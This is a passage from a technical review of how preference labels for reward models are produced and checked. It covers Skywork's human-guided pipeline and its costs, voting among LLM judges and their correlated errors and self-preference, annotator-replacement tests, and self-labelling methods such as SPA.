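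The 2.3-point gain is harder to interpret. The team describes a pipeline that trains the reward model on silver labels and uses gold labels to test it and guide the judges. If the judges saw no gold examples, human labels could have helped only in choosing a better checkpoint or better pairs to label, which seems too little to explain 2.3 points. The reward model in this condition probably trained on the human-labelled pairs as well, in which case the gain mostly measures the value of human labels as training data.

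The 0.9-point gain is more relevant to whether a small gold set can improve a large silver one, because it came from showing gold examples to the judges. The evidence for it is fairly thin, since the team reports a single round and no repeated runs. The gain is probably real, because it is larger than the differences of up to 0.6 points that came from the choice of pairs alone in the experiment on annotators' tools, but its size is uncertain. Human guidance also did better in the team's comparison over eight rounds.

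None of these conditions shows how much the search for the reward model's errors helped. That would require comparing labelling pairs near its mistakes with labelling the same number of random pairs, with the judges seeing gold examples in both cases. Labelling more of the pairs that are hard for the reward model makes sense, but random selection might do nearly as well if many of those pairs are near ties or have wrong gold labels.

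### How often the judges matched the gold labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the gold pairs relabelled by judges with human guidance, by unaided people and by LLMs alone. The table gives the share of original gold labels each method matched.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone | 75% | 63% |
| LLMs with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| LLMs with human curation and retrieved gold examples | 93% | 84% |
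| People without LLM tools | 81% | 76% |

Human curation and retrieved examples together raised the judges' agreement with the gold labels from 75% to 93% on objective pairs, and from 63% to 84% on subjective ones. The retrieved examples account for 6 and 7 points of these gains. The source of the rest is less clear, because the paper does not explain what people did in the "human curation" condition. If they helped relabel the pairs, part of the rise from 75% to 87% on objective pairs comes from people agreeing with other people.

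On these figures, guided judges reproduced the reference labels better than people working without LLM tools did. The comparison favours the judges, however, because the annotators who made those labels had help from LLMs. The result is useful, but less surprising than it would be if those annotators had worked without LLMs.

A fair comparison between the judges and people would require a second group of annotators to relabel the same pairs under the full protocol. If the two groups agreed on 84% of subjective pairs, the judges' 84% would be as good as a second human opinion. If the groups agreed on only 78%, the judges would be matching the first group better than other people could, which would suggest that they had picked up that group's particular habits.

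The retrieved examples may also have included some of the answers. The search ranks gold pairs by similarity, so when the team relabelled a gold pair for the test, a simple search would have returned that same pair first, with its human label, and the judges could have copied it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues do not say whether they kept a pair's own label out of its examples. This matters only for the test, since unchecked pairs in the normal pipeline have no gold label.

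They probably did exclude it, because judges that were shown the labels should have matched more than 93% and 84% of them. A partial leak is still possible. The team removed duplicates only when the conversation, the chosen answer and the rejected answer were all the same, so the data could still contain the same prompt with slightly different answers, or two copies of a pair with opposite labels in their original datasets. Once annotators had corrected one copy, it would reveal the correct label for the other. Leaving out every example with the same prompt would be an easy way to prevent this.

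Even without any leak, agreement is likely to be lower on the pairs that the judges label in practice. The gold set leaves out pairs that annotators could not decide, and the search for new pairs targets cases like those the reward model gets wrong. On subjective pairs from the unchecked pool, agreement is therefore likely to be below the 84% found on subjective gold pairs.

### What the labels cost

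Liu, Zeng and colleagues give a simple formula for planning such a project:

B ≈ c_H × gold pairs + c_L1 × silver pairs + c_L2 × filtered pairs

B is the total budget, c_H is the price of a human label, c_L1 is the price of an LLM label guided by gold examples, and c_L2 is the price of putting a pair through the automatic second stage. c_L2 is the lowest of the three prices because the second stage relies mostly on a reward model and uses LLM judges for only some of the pairs.

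The worked example has a budget of $50,000 and prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01. The goal is for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to match the best earlier open one, which has 70 billion. In an experiment on an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset, 1.8% of the curated pairs, or about 290,000, were enough to achieve this.

They first consider spending the whole budget on 100,000 gold labels, which would leave the developer well short of 290,000 pairs. They prefer to buy 50,000 gold labels and divide the other $25,000 between 500,000 silver labels and "several million" filtered pairs. But 500,000 silver labels at $0.05 each cost $25,000, which leaves nothing for filtering. The table uses three million for "several million" and shows the plan beside one that fits the budget.

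| Labels | Price each | Paper's plan | A plan that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | $0.50 | 50,000 for $25,000 | 50,000 for $25,000 |
| Silver | $0.05 | 500,000 for $25,000 | 300,000 for $15,000 |
| Filtered | $0.01 | 3 million for $30,000 | 1 million for $10,000 |
| Total | | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The cheaper plan still produces 1.35 million pairs, more than the one million that the paper says the money would buy, but they might not be good enough. The 290,000 pairs in the experiment were a small sample from a dataset that the whole pipeline had already cleaned. A developer who buys only 50,000 gold labels would have fewer examples to guide the judges, and might need more pairs to reach the same score.

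The total also depends heavily on the price of human work. At $0.70 each, the top of Skywork's range, the gold labels in the cheaper plan would cost $35,000 and raise the total to $60,000. The formula excludes the cost of writing notes for every pair and of training a new reward model in each round.

A silver label may also cost more than $0.05. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe the extra cost of retrieved examples as minimal. The search itself is cheap, but a prompt with eight example pairs contains 18 answers instead of two, and several models process it more than once. At $0.05 per label, the judges would have to be inexpensive models, which limits how far a developer can improve silver labels by choosing stronger ones.

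A gold label costs ten times as much as a silver one, but the judges can reuse it as an example in many prompts. With eight examples in each of the cheaper plan's 300,000 prompts, each of the 50,000 gold labels would appear in 48 prompts on average. A developer could halve the gold set and spend the savings on another 250,000 silver labels. Each gold label would then appear in 176 prompts on average, so a mistake in one would affect more prompts, and the examples would be less similar to the pairs being labelled. The one-round ablation used a single gold set, so it doesn't show which balance is best.

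## Labelling by agreement among several language models

Skywork's silver labels came from votes among several language models that had gold examples in their prompts. Voting is a common remedy for unreliable LLM judges, and it works well when the judges make different mistakes. The more often they make the same mistake, the less voting improves on a single judge, and the resulting wrong labels look well supported.

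### Skywork's two-step vote

Liu, Zeng and colleagues had each model judge the same pair several times and took its most frequent answer as its verdict, a method called self-consistency. They then merged the verdicts of the different models so that no single model's bias would decide the label.

The first step is to run the same judge several times, because a language model picks its words partly by chance and may choose answer A on one run and answer B on the next. If a judge picks the right answer 70% of the time on some pair, the majority of five runs will be right about 84% of the time. But the majority will be wrong just as often if the judge picks the wrong answer 70% of the time, perhaps because that answer is longer. Repetition makes the verdict more stable in both cases, so correcting a bias requires a different model.

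Counting in two steps can also give a different result from counting all the runs together. Suppose three models judge a pair five times each:

| Model | Runs for answer A | Runs for answer B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 | B |
| Second | 3 | 2 | A |
| Third | 3 | 2 | A |
| All runs | 6 | 9 | |

Answer A wins by two verdicts to one, though B has more runs. Counting one verdict per model stops a single model with very consistent runs from outvoting two others, but it ignores how divided the runs of those two were. It also stops cheap models from dominating. When the team later tested its judges on benchmarks, it could not afford many runs of expensive models such as OpenAI's o3, so a simple count of runs would have given the cheapest models more weight.

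Randomising the order of the two answers helps most if the program draws a new order for every run. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will then split its votes on a close pair. If the program draws the order only once per pair, that judge will favour the same answer in every run, and so will every other judge with the same bias.

When Liu, Zeng and colleagues inspected early labels, they noticed strong biases in individual models, especially on questions with several good answers or none. Their early panel of nine models was also less varied than its size suggests, because three were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and two were versions of Meta's Llama. If all nine had equal votes, these five could have outvoted the other four.

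### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose three judges are each right on 75% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent, meaning one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right on 0.75³, or 42%, of pairs. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 42%. The majority is therefore right on 84% of pairs. With nine such judges the majority is right on 95%, and with enough judges it would almost never be wrong.

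Now suppose that all the judges fail together on 15% of pairs, perhaps because they share a factual error or a bias towards confident prose. Each is still right on 75% of all pairs, so it must be right on 88% (0.75 / 0.85) of the remaining ones. If the judges' mistakes on those remaining pairs are independent, a majority of three is right on 96% of them, or 82% of all pairs.

| Number of judges | Independent mistakes | Shared failure on 15% of pairs |
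|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 82% |
| 9 | 95% | Just under 85% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | 85% |

With three judges, accuracy is almost the same whether their mistakes are independent or they share failures. Going from three judges to nine triples the cost and adds 11 points if their mistakes are independent, but 3 points if they share failures. With shared failures, accuracy stays at or below 85% however many judges are added.

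Shared failures also make unanimous labels less reliable. With three independent judges, a unanimous label is right 96% of the time and a two-to-one label 75% of the time, so a developer might sensibly keep only the unanimous ones. With the shared failures, a unanimous label is right only 79% of the time and a split label 88%. Every pair on which the judges fail together gets a unanimous label, so keeping only unanimous labels would discard the more accurate group. Real judges' failures won't overlap so completely, but any shared error makes a unanimous label less trustworthy than it would be if the judges were independent.

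A developer can't detect this problem by checking how often the judges agree. Two independent judges who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs. Two judges with the shared failures agree on 82.4%, so the worse panel looks more consistent. To tell the panels apart, the developer needs gold labels to measure each judge's accuracy.

### Weighting the more reliable judges

Giving every judge an equal vote wastes information when some judges are more accurate than others. If a judge is right 90% of the time, its vote for A multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, while a vote from a judge that is right 75% of the time multiplies them by three. If the judges make mistakes independently, one vote from the 90% judge balances two votes from 75% judges and outweighs five from 60% judges.

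In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate such weights without knowing any of the right answers, using the example of doctors assessing the same patients. Applied to LLM judges, the method starts with a provisional answer for each pair, such as the majority vote. It measures each judge's error rates against those answers, recalculates the answers with more weight on the judges with lower error rates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It estimates a separate error rate for each possible answer, so it can also correct for a judge that picks the first response in a pair too often.

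The method assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent given the true answer. Suppose three of a panel's five judges are near copies that always vote alike and are right 70% of the time. The other two are independent and right 80% of the time. The copies win every majority vote, so the first pass estimates their accuracy at 100%. Each independent judge agrees with the copies on only 62% of pairs, so its accuracy is estimated at 62%. The weighting then gives even more influence to the copies, which already decided every vote.

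Gold labels avoid this problem because a developer can measure each judge against people instead of against the other judges. With 200 gold pairs, the estimate for a judge that is right 75% of the time has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to spot a poor judge but too large to rank several good ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had far more gold pairs, but they say only that the second step merges the models' results, and they mention no weights.

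### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used questions with known answers. It compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another, Helm. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

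Each question on Helm has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would match a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. On average, they matched 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, where questions mostly have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Almost every pair of models matched more often than they would have by chance.

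Models from the same company matched more often, as did models built on the same architecture. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was also associated with 5.5 points more matching, compared with 2.2 points for coming from the same company. A Google model and a Writer model on Helm gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Choosing judges from different companies is therefore only a partial remedy, and replacing weak judges with strong ones may make the panel less diverse.

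Some of this matching may be harmless. A well-written wrong option attracts anyone who half understands the question, and if the answer key is wrong, the best models will all be marked wrong for the same answer. Neither explanation seems likely to account for a gap as large as 60% against 33%, but wrong answer keys could explain part of the link between matching and accuracy.

The 60% also doesn't apply directly to preference labels, because a preference pair has only one wrong choice and two judges that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is how often both judges are wrong on the same pair, compared with what their individual accuracies would predict.

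Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that makes this comparison:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. For the invented judges with shared failures, observed agreement is 0.824 and expected agreement is 0.625, so their similarity is 0.53. Independent judges would score 0, and judges that always agreed would score 1. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that are both nearly undecided count as similar even if they choose different options.

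Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after this adjustment for accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that developers use as judges. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained seven-to-nine-billion-parameter models on silver labels made by smaller models already trained on the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved by 7.4 points on average and became more accurate than the models that labelled their data. They gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes had differed most at the start; the correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85. This correlation shrank to −0.35 once the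 researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, so much of it reflects differences in accuracy. The remaining correlation still suggests that a developer should choose labelling models whose mistakes differ from those of the model being trained, as well as from each other's.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier on questions with one right answer. Mistakes about tone or helpfulness might vary more, or less if developers trained their models on the same public preference data.

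### Judges that favour answers like their own

Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between models. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for all the other models. The judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overrated models from its own company most. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

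Goel and colleagues found the same tendency when models graded written answers. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to up to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and marks were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

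This matters for silver labels because language models wrote most of the answers in Skywork's public data. A judge may well have compared an answer from itself, or from another model in its family, with one from an unrelated model. Excluding models from judging their own answers would help, but a model from the same family, or a similar one from another company, could still favour those answers.

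Self-preference is hard to measure separately from good judgment, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared each judge with a panel of three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). It subtracted the win rate that the panel gave the judge's answers from the win rate that the judge gave them, and counted any positive difference as self-preference.

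Subtracting the panel's preference rate changes some conclusions. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen only with the Llama model, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, would instead suggest a slight bias by Qwen towards its own answers.

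Small models had by far the largest bias towards their own answers. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the panel did, compared with 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion. Style accounts for part of this bias. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, the gap for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

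The method treats the panel's verdict as the true quality of an answer. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that the three models' biases are small or roughly cancel out, but evidence of shared errors casts doubt on that assumption. If all three models favoured the style of Qwen's answers, the method would count that preference as quality.

### When the totals match but the labels don't

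Chen and colleagues call the panel's verdicts "gold", although no person made them. To check the verdicts, they had annotators compare 100 pairs of answers from the larger and smaller Llama-3.1 models. The panel gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and the annotators gave it 63%, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of individual pairs.

Both results can hold because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the win rates. The panel and the annotators disagreed on 26 pairs. The panel preferred the larger model and the annotators the smaller one on about 14 or 15 of these, and the reverse was true on the other 11 or 12. Only the difference of three affects the win rates. (The exact split would be 14.5 to 11.5, so the published figures probably include a tie.) The win rates would have matched just as well with 50 disagreements split almost evenly.

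The 74% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because two sets of labels that favoured the larger model 66% and 63% of the time, but were otherwise unrelated, would agree on 54% of pairs. The panel's result is a little under halfway between 54% and perfect agreement. With 100 pairs, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 65% to 83%. Some of the 26 disagreements must also come from pairs on which people disagree with one another, so they aren't all mistakes by the panel.

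The win rate is the figure that matters for ranking two chat models, and a three-point error may be acceptable. Agreement on individual pairs matters more for training a reward model, because about a quarter of the panel's labels would contradict the annotators'. The panel's win rate was close to the annotators', which suggests that the panel didn't strongly favour the larger model. This similarity doesn't rule out a preference for longer or more confident answers, because each model will have written the longer answer some of the time.

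An excess of 2.1 points in the self-preference score is smaller than the three-point gap between the panel and the annotators, so it could mean slight self-preference or none, but an excess of 41.7 points is far too large to come from errors in the panel.

### Skywork's judges compared with its reward models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues also tested all their LLM judges as a single judge on the seven benchmarks they used for reward models. The table compares this ensemble with two of their reward models, both with 8 billion parameters. They trained the main release on the 26 million curated pairs, and the experimental one on those pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels swapped.

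| Benchmark | Judge ensemble | Main reward model | Experimental reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 89.6 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| PPE Preference | 75.7 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| RewardBench v2 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Average of all seven | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

The ensemble leads on PPE Correctness and JudgeBench, where one answer is verifiably right, and trails on the other benchmarks shown. On average, it matches the main reward model and is 2.6 points behind the experimental one. A small reward model that scores each answer once takes far less compute than a large panel whose members each answer several times. This practical advantage holds despite an outsider's doubts about the benchmarks, which are discussed later.

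Averaging is part of the reason a model trained largely on the judges' labels could beat the judges. If the judges' mistakes on similar pairs point in different directions, training evens them out. Human labels also helped the reward models, through the gold examples in the judges' prompts and the choice of training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't mention giving the ensemble gold examples during the benchmark test, so the judges may have lacked the human guidance that the reward models had.

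The ensemble's lead on correctness probably comes more from its strongest members than from the vote. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini alone scored 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting, only 1.6 points below the ensemble, while GPT-4o scored 59.8. Working through a proof or program step by step helps a judge find errors, but a reward model has to give its score without writing out its reasoning.

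Without human guidance, the team got much weaker results than the ensemble's benchmark scores might suggest. In the one-round ablation, votes among LLM judges alone had barely helped. In a longer comparison, the team accepted pairs whose labels matched its current reward model's predictions and sent the rest to LLM judges that had no gold examples. After eight rounds, training on the resulting data had raised the reward model's score from 71.0 to 74.2. Data from the human-guided pipeline raised it from the same starting point to 79.0, or to 83.0 when the team also added pairs with corrected labels. The judges' agreement therefore did improve the data, but by less than half as much as the human-guided pipeline.

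### A test for replacing a human annotator

A developer can't easily tell whether an LLM judge that agrees with people 74% of the time is good enough without knowing how often people agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), published at the language-processing conference ACL, therefore uses the human annotators as the standard. Its test compares the LLM with each annotator in turn and measures which of the two is closer to the remaining annotators.

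Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each label the same 100 preference pairs, and so does the LLM. The test then runs as follows.

1. Set Ana's labels aside. For each pair, calculate the share of the remaining annotators, Ben and Cara, who agree with the LLM, and the share who agree with Ana.
2. Count the pairs on which the LLM did at least as well as Ana, and those on which Ana did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both. If the LLM did better on 12 pairs, Ana did better on 18, and they tied on 70, the LLM gets 82% and Ana gets 88%.
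3. Choose how far behind Ana the LLM may fall, given that it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues allow 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test, a standard test for differences between matched results, to check whether the gap is reliably smaller than that allowance. Here the gap is 6 points, with a standard error of about 5.5.
5. Repeat these steps with Ben and then Cara set aside, and adjust the results for having run three tests, since each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.
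6. Accept the LLM if it passes against at least half of the annotators.

In this invented case, the LLM fails if Ana is a crowdworker, because a true gap of 10 points or more could easily have produced these results. It passes if she is an expert, because a true gap of 20 points is very unlikely. The same labels can therefore lead to opposite decisions. The allowance is larger for an expert because expert labour costs more. That makes sense for a budget, but an LLM that passes against experts may still be less accurate than they are.

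Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro. Two of the models could not process images, so they were tested on only eight of the datasets. The table shows the results for prompts without examples.

| Dataset | What the annotators did | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S | Guessed the star rating of restaurant reviews | 6 of 6 |
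| CEBaB-A | Marked opinions on aspects of restaurants | 5 of 6 |
| Framing | Answered questions about climate articles | 5 of 6 |
| WAX | Named the relationship between two words | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assessed chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rated the quality of prompts | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Scored features of skin lesions in images | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Described abstract shapes | 1 of 4 |
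| SummEval | Rated summaries | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compared two chatbot conversations | 0 of 6 |

That makes 25 passes in 56 attempts. With four solved examples in the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset on which no model passed. MT-Bench is also the dataset closest to preference labelling. But it had only 120 items, with about two expert labels each, and the experts agreed with one another just 66% of the time. Even a good judge would have difficulty passing with so little data, so the failure is weak evidence against LLM judges.

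Calderon and colleagues tried majority votes across models and prompts on five of the datasets, using samples of 100 items, and found no improvement over a single model with a few examples in its prompt. On MT-Bench, all the combined judges did worse than GPT-4o alone. One would expect this if the weaker models mostly added their own mistakes to those they shared with GPT-4o.

### A newer version for scattered labels

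The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same few people to label all the items, which is rare in preference data, where each member of a large crowd may contribute a handful of labels. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. The LLM passes if disagreement reliably rises by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

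Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini-3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. When prompts told the model to reason step by step, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) passed. The pass rate was 37% with a plain prompt and 41% with a majority vote over three kinds of prompt, so voting within one model brought a small gain.

On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, agreement among three people was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing one of them with Gemini-3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while the two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24. Some current models may therefore be closer to the consensus on such questions than a typical annotator is.

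The test can check only whether an LLM preserves what the annotators have in common. When people agree little more often than they would by chance, there is hardly anything to preserve, so even a judge that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs. A judge that follows the majority view can also pass easily while ignoring a minority that consistently prefers something else.

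A pass also means little if the annotators had help from a similar LLM, as Skywork's did. A fair test would need a separate sample labelled by people working without LLMs, although those people would be less accurate on difficult coding or mathematics questions.

Both tests replace one person on a panel, but a developer who makes silver labels usually replaces the whole panel. Three people who are each right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, produce a majority that is right 84% of the time. An LLM judge that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than any one of those people. But if three such judges all fail together on 15% of pairs and their other mistakes are independent, their majority is also right only 84% of the time, and adding more judges like these can raise that by less than one point.

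## Starting from a few human labels and letting the model label the rest

A developer can avoid paying for a panel of judges by having the model in training label its own data. The model learns from a small set of labelled pairs, labels many more, and trains on those labels, often for several rounds. Each label costs almost nothing, but the judge and the learner are the same model, so nothing outside the loop corrects its mistakes.

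Liu, Zeng and colleagues name two such methods as the closest to Skywork's pipeline. In one, a chat model compares its own answers. In the other, a reward model labels existing pairs and keeps only the labels it gives a high probability. By contrast, Skywork searched for new pairs similar to those its reward model got wrong.

### A chat model that judges its own answers

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. They trained it on 2,000 preference pairs, 3.3% of the 60,000 in their copy of UltraFeedback, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model called the reference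 model.

A policy trained this way has an implied reward for any answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, and β is a constant. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

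P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])

Suppose β is 0.1, as in the paper, and training has raised the log-probability of a short answer from −60 to −58 and that of a long answer from −110 to −100. The gains are 2 and 10, and σ(0.1 × (10 − 2)) is 0.69, so the policy labels the long answer as better. It is still far more likely to write the short one, mainly because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability for each answer corrects for this effect of length. When Kim, Lee and colleagues left out the reference model in one round, the policy gained only half as much.

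The correction is incomplete because the gains also add up word by word, so a long answer in a favoured style can get a high reward just by being longer.

The team ran three rounds, with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to every prompt, labelled the one with the higher implied reward as "chosen", and was then trained on the resulting pairs.

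The method, SPA, keeps every pair, even if the probability was barely above 0.5. To limit the damage from wrong labels, it softens the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence, so that training treats each of those labels as 90% likely to be right. SPA estimates confidence by extrapolating the change from the previous round's policy to the current one, which imitates a policy with more training. This may make the confidence estimates more accurate, but it also exaggerates any bias the policy has just learned.

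The guard softens the same share of labels no matter how many are wrong. If 250 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it softens 100, so at least 150 wrong labels keep their full weight. In an ablation, adding the guard raised the main win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%, so most of SPA's improvement came from the extra pairs.

### How SPA compared with other labellers

The team used two tests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10.

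The team also ran the loop with two other labellers. One was a copy of the starting model, tuned on the seed pairs to act as an LLM judge. The other was PairRM, a small reward model that other researchers had trained on about 500,000 pairs.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.6% | 4.7% | 6.34 |
| DPO on the 2,000 seed pairs | 9.0% | 7.7% | 6.81 |
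| DPO on all of UltraFeedback | 11.8% | 10.0% | 6.87 |
| Seed, then labels from the LLM judge | 9.3% | 9.2% | 6.67 |
| Seed, then labels from PairRM | 11.9% | 9.5% | 6.98 |
| Seed, then SPA | 15.4% | 21.1% | 6.94 |

SPA did better than training on every label in the dataset, and better than PairRM on AlpacaEval, though not on MT-Bench. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that PairRM did worse on AlpacaEval because the policy's answers became less like the data PairRM was trained on. In SPA, each round of training updates the policy's own judgments along with its answers.

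More seed labels still helped. Using 0.8% of UltraFeedback's labels as the seed gave a length-controlled win rate of 10.4% after two rounds, while using 3.3% gave 16.2% and using 10% gave 18.5%.

The paper calls these labels "gold" and describes them as human-annotated, but they come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. GPT-4 also scored the MT-Bench answers. The experiment therefore measured how well a policy can generalize GPT-4's preferences, and human preferences may be harder to generalize from 2,000 examples.

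### Longer answers and a third round with little gain

The starting model's answers averaged 901 characters. Training on the seed doubled this to 1,802, and two rounds of self-labelling raised it to 2,749. In the third round, the plain win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. This fall could be chance, because the length-controlled rate after two rounds ranged from 13.8% to 16.4% across three random choices of seed. Even so, there is no good evidence that the third round's gain came from anything except the judge's preference for longer answers.

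The same pattern appears with Llama-3-8B. Compared with DPO on the seed alone, SPA raised the plain win rate from 25.4% to 34.8% but the length-controlled rate only from 24.2% to 25.0%. The team stopped after two rounds with Llama because Mistral had not improved beyond the second round. Mistral's MT-Bench scores barely changed in coding and fell in mathematics.

One of the paper's sample answers shows how a longer answer can hide a mistake. Asked who Larry Page is, the starting model wrote a short paragraph that correctly placed his first degree at the University of Michigan. After training with SPA, the model wrote four paragraphs and placed the degree at Stanford. The paper presents this second answer as an example of a more detailed and informative one.

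Kim, Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the model's own labels were right. The answers were new, so there were no existing labels to check against, but people could have judged a sample of a few hundred.

### A reward model that keeps its confident labels

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used a similar loop to improve reward models. Two of their three models were general language models that read both answers in one prompt and predict the letter of the better one. The probability of that letter is the model's confidence. Each round has three steps:

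1. The current model labels every pair in a large unlabelled pool.
2. A program keeps the labels with a confidence of at least 0.8.
3. The team trains a fresh copy of the original model on those labels and the labelled seed.

Training a model on all its own labels should in theory not improve it, because the labels only repeat what it already predicts. Training it only on the labels it is confident about can help if what it learns from them carries over to harder pairs. For example, a model that recognises code that crashes might learn from thousands of clear cases to notice subtler bugs.

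SPA's labels are permanent because each round uses new prompts. He et al. instead relabel the whole pool in every round, so a later model can correct an earlier mistake, though it is less likely to do so if it has just trained on that mistake.

For two of the models, the team combined eight public datasets containing 700,000 pairs and hid most of the labels. The third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so it started without a seed and labelled pairs from another dataset. The scores are averages on RewardBench, a 2,985-pair test of reward models.

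| Model | Labelled seed | Before self-labelling | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM | None | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | Not given |

Gains nearly stopped after round 2 for Gemma and after round 1 for PairRM. Llama still improved in round 3, but only by 1.4 points.

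With self-labelling, Llama came within two points of full supervision using a sixteenth of the labels. Trained on a quarter of the labels without self-labelling, it scored 83.7, so three rounds of self-labelling replaced about 131,000 ordinary labels on this test. That is a real saving, but the remaining 525,000 labels added only 2.5 points, so any method had little left to gain. He and colleagues started Llama with the smaller seed for this reason.

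The Gemma result is less reliable. Almost all of Gemma's 6.9-point gain in round 2 came from reasoning, where its score fell from 51.6 to 41.4 in round 1 and then rose to 68.1. With swings that large and no repeated runs, it is hard to say how much Gemma would gain in another run.

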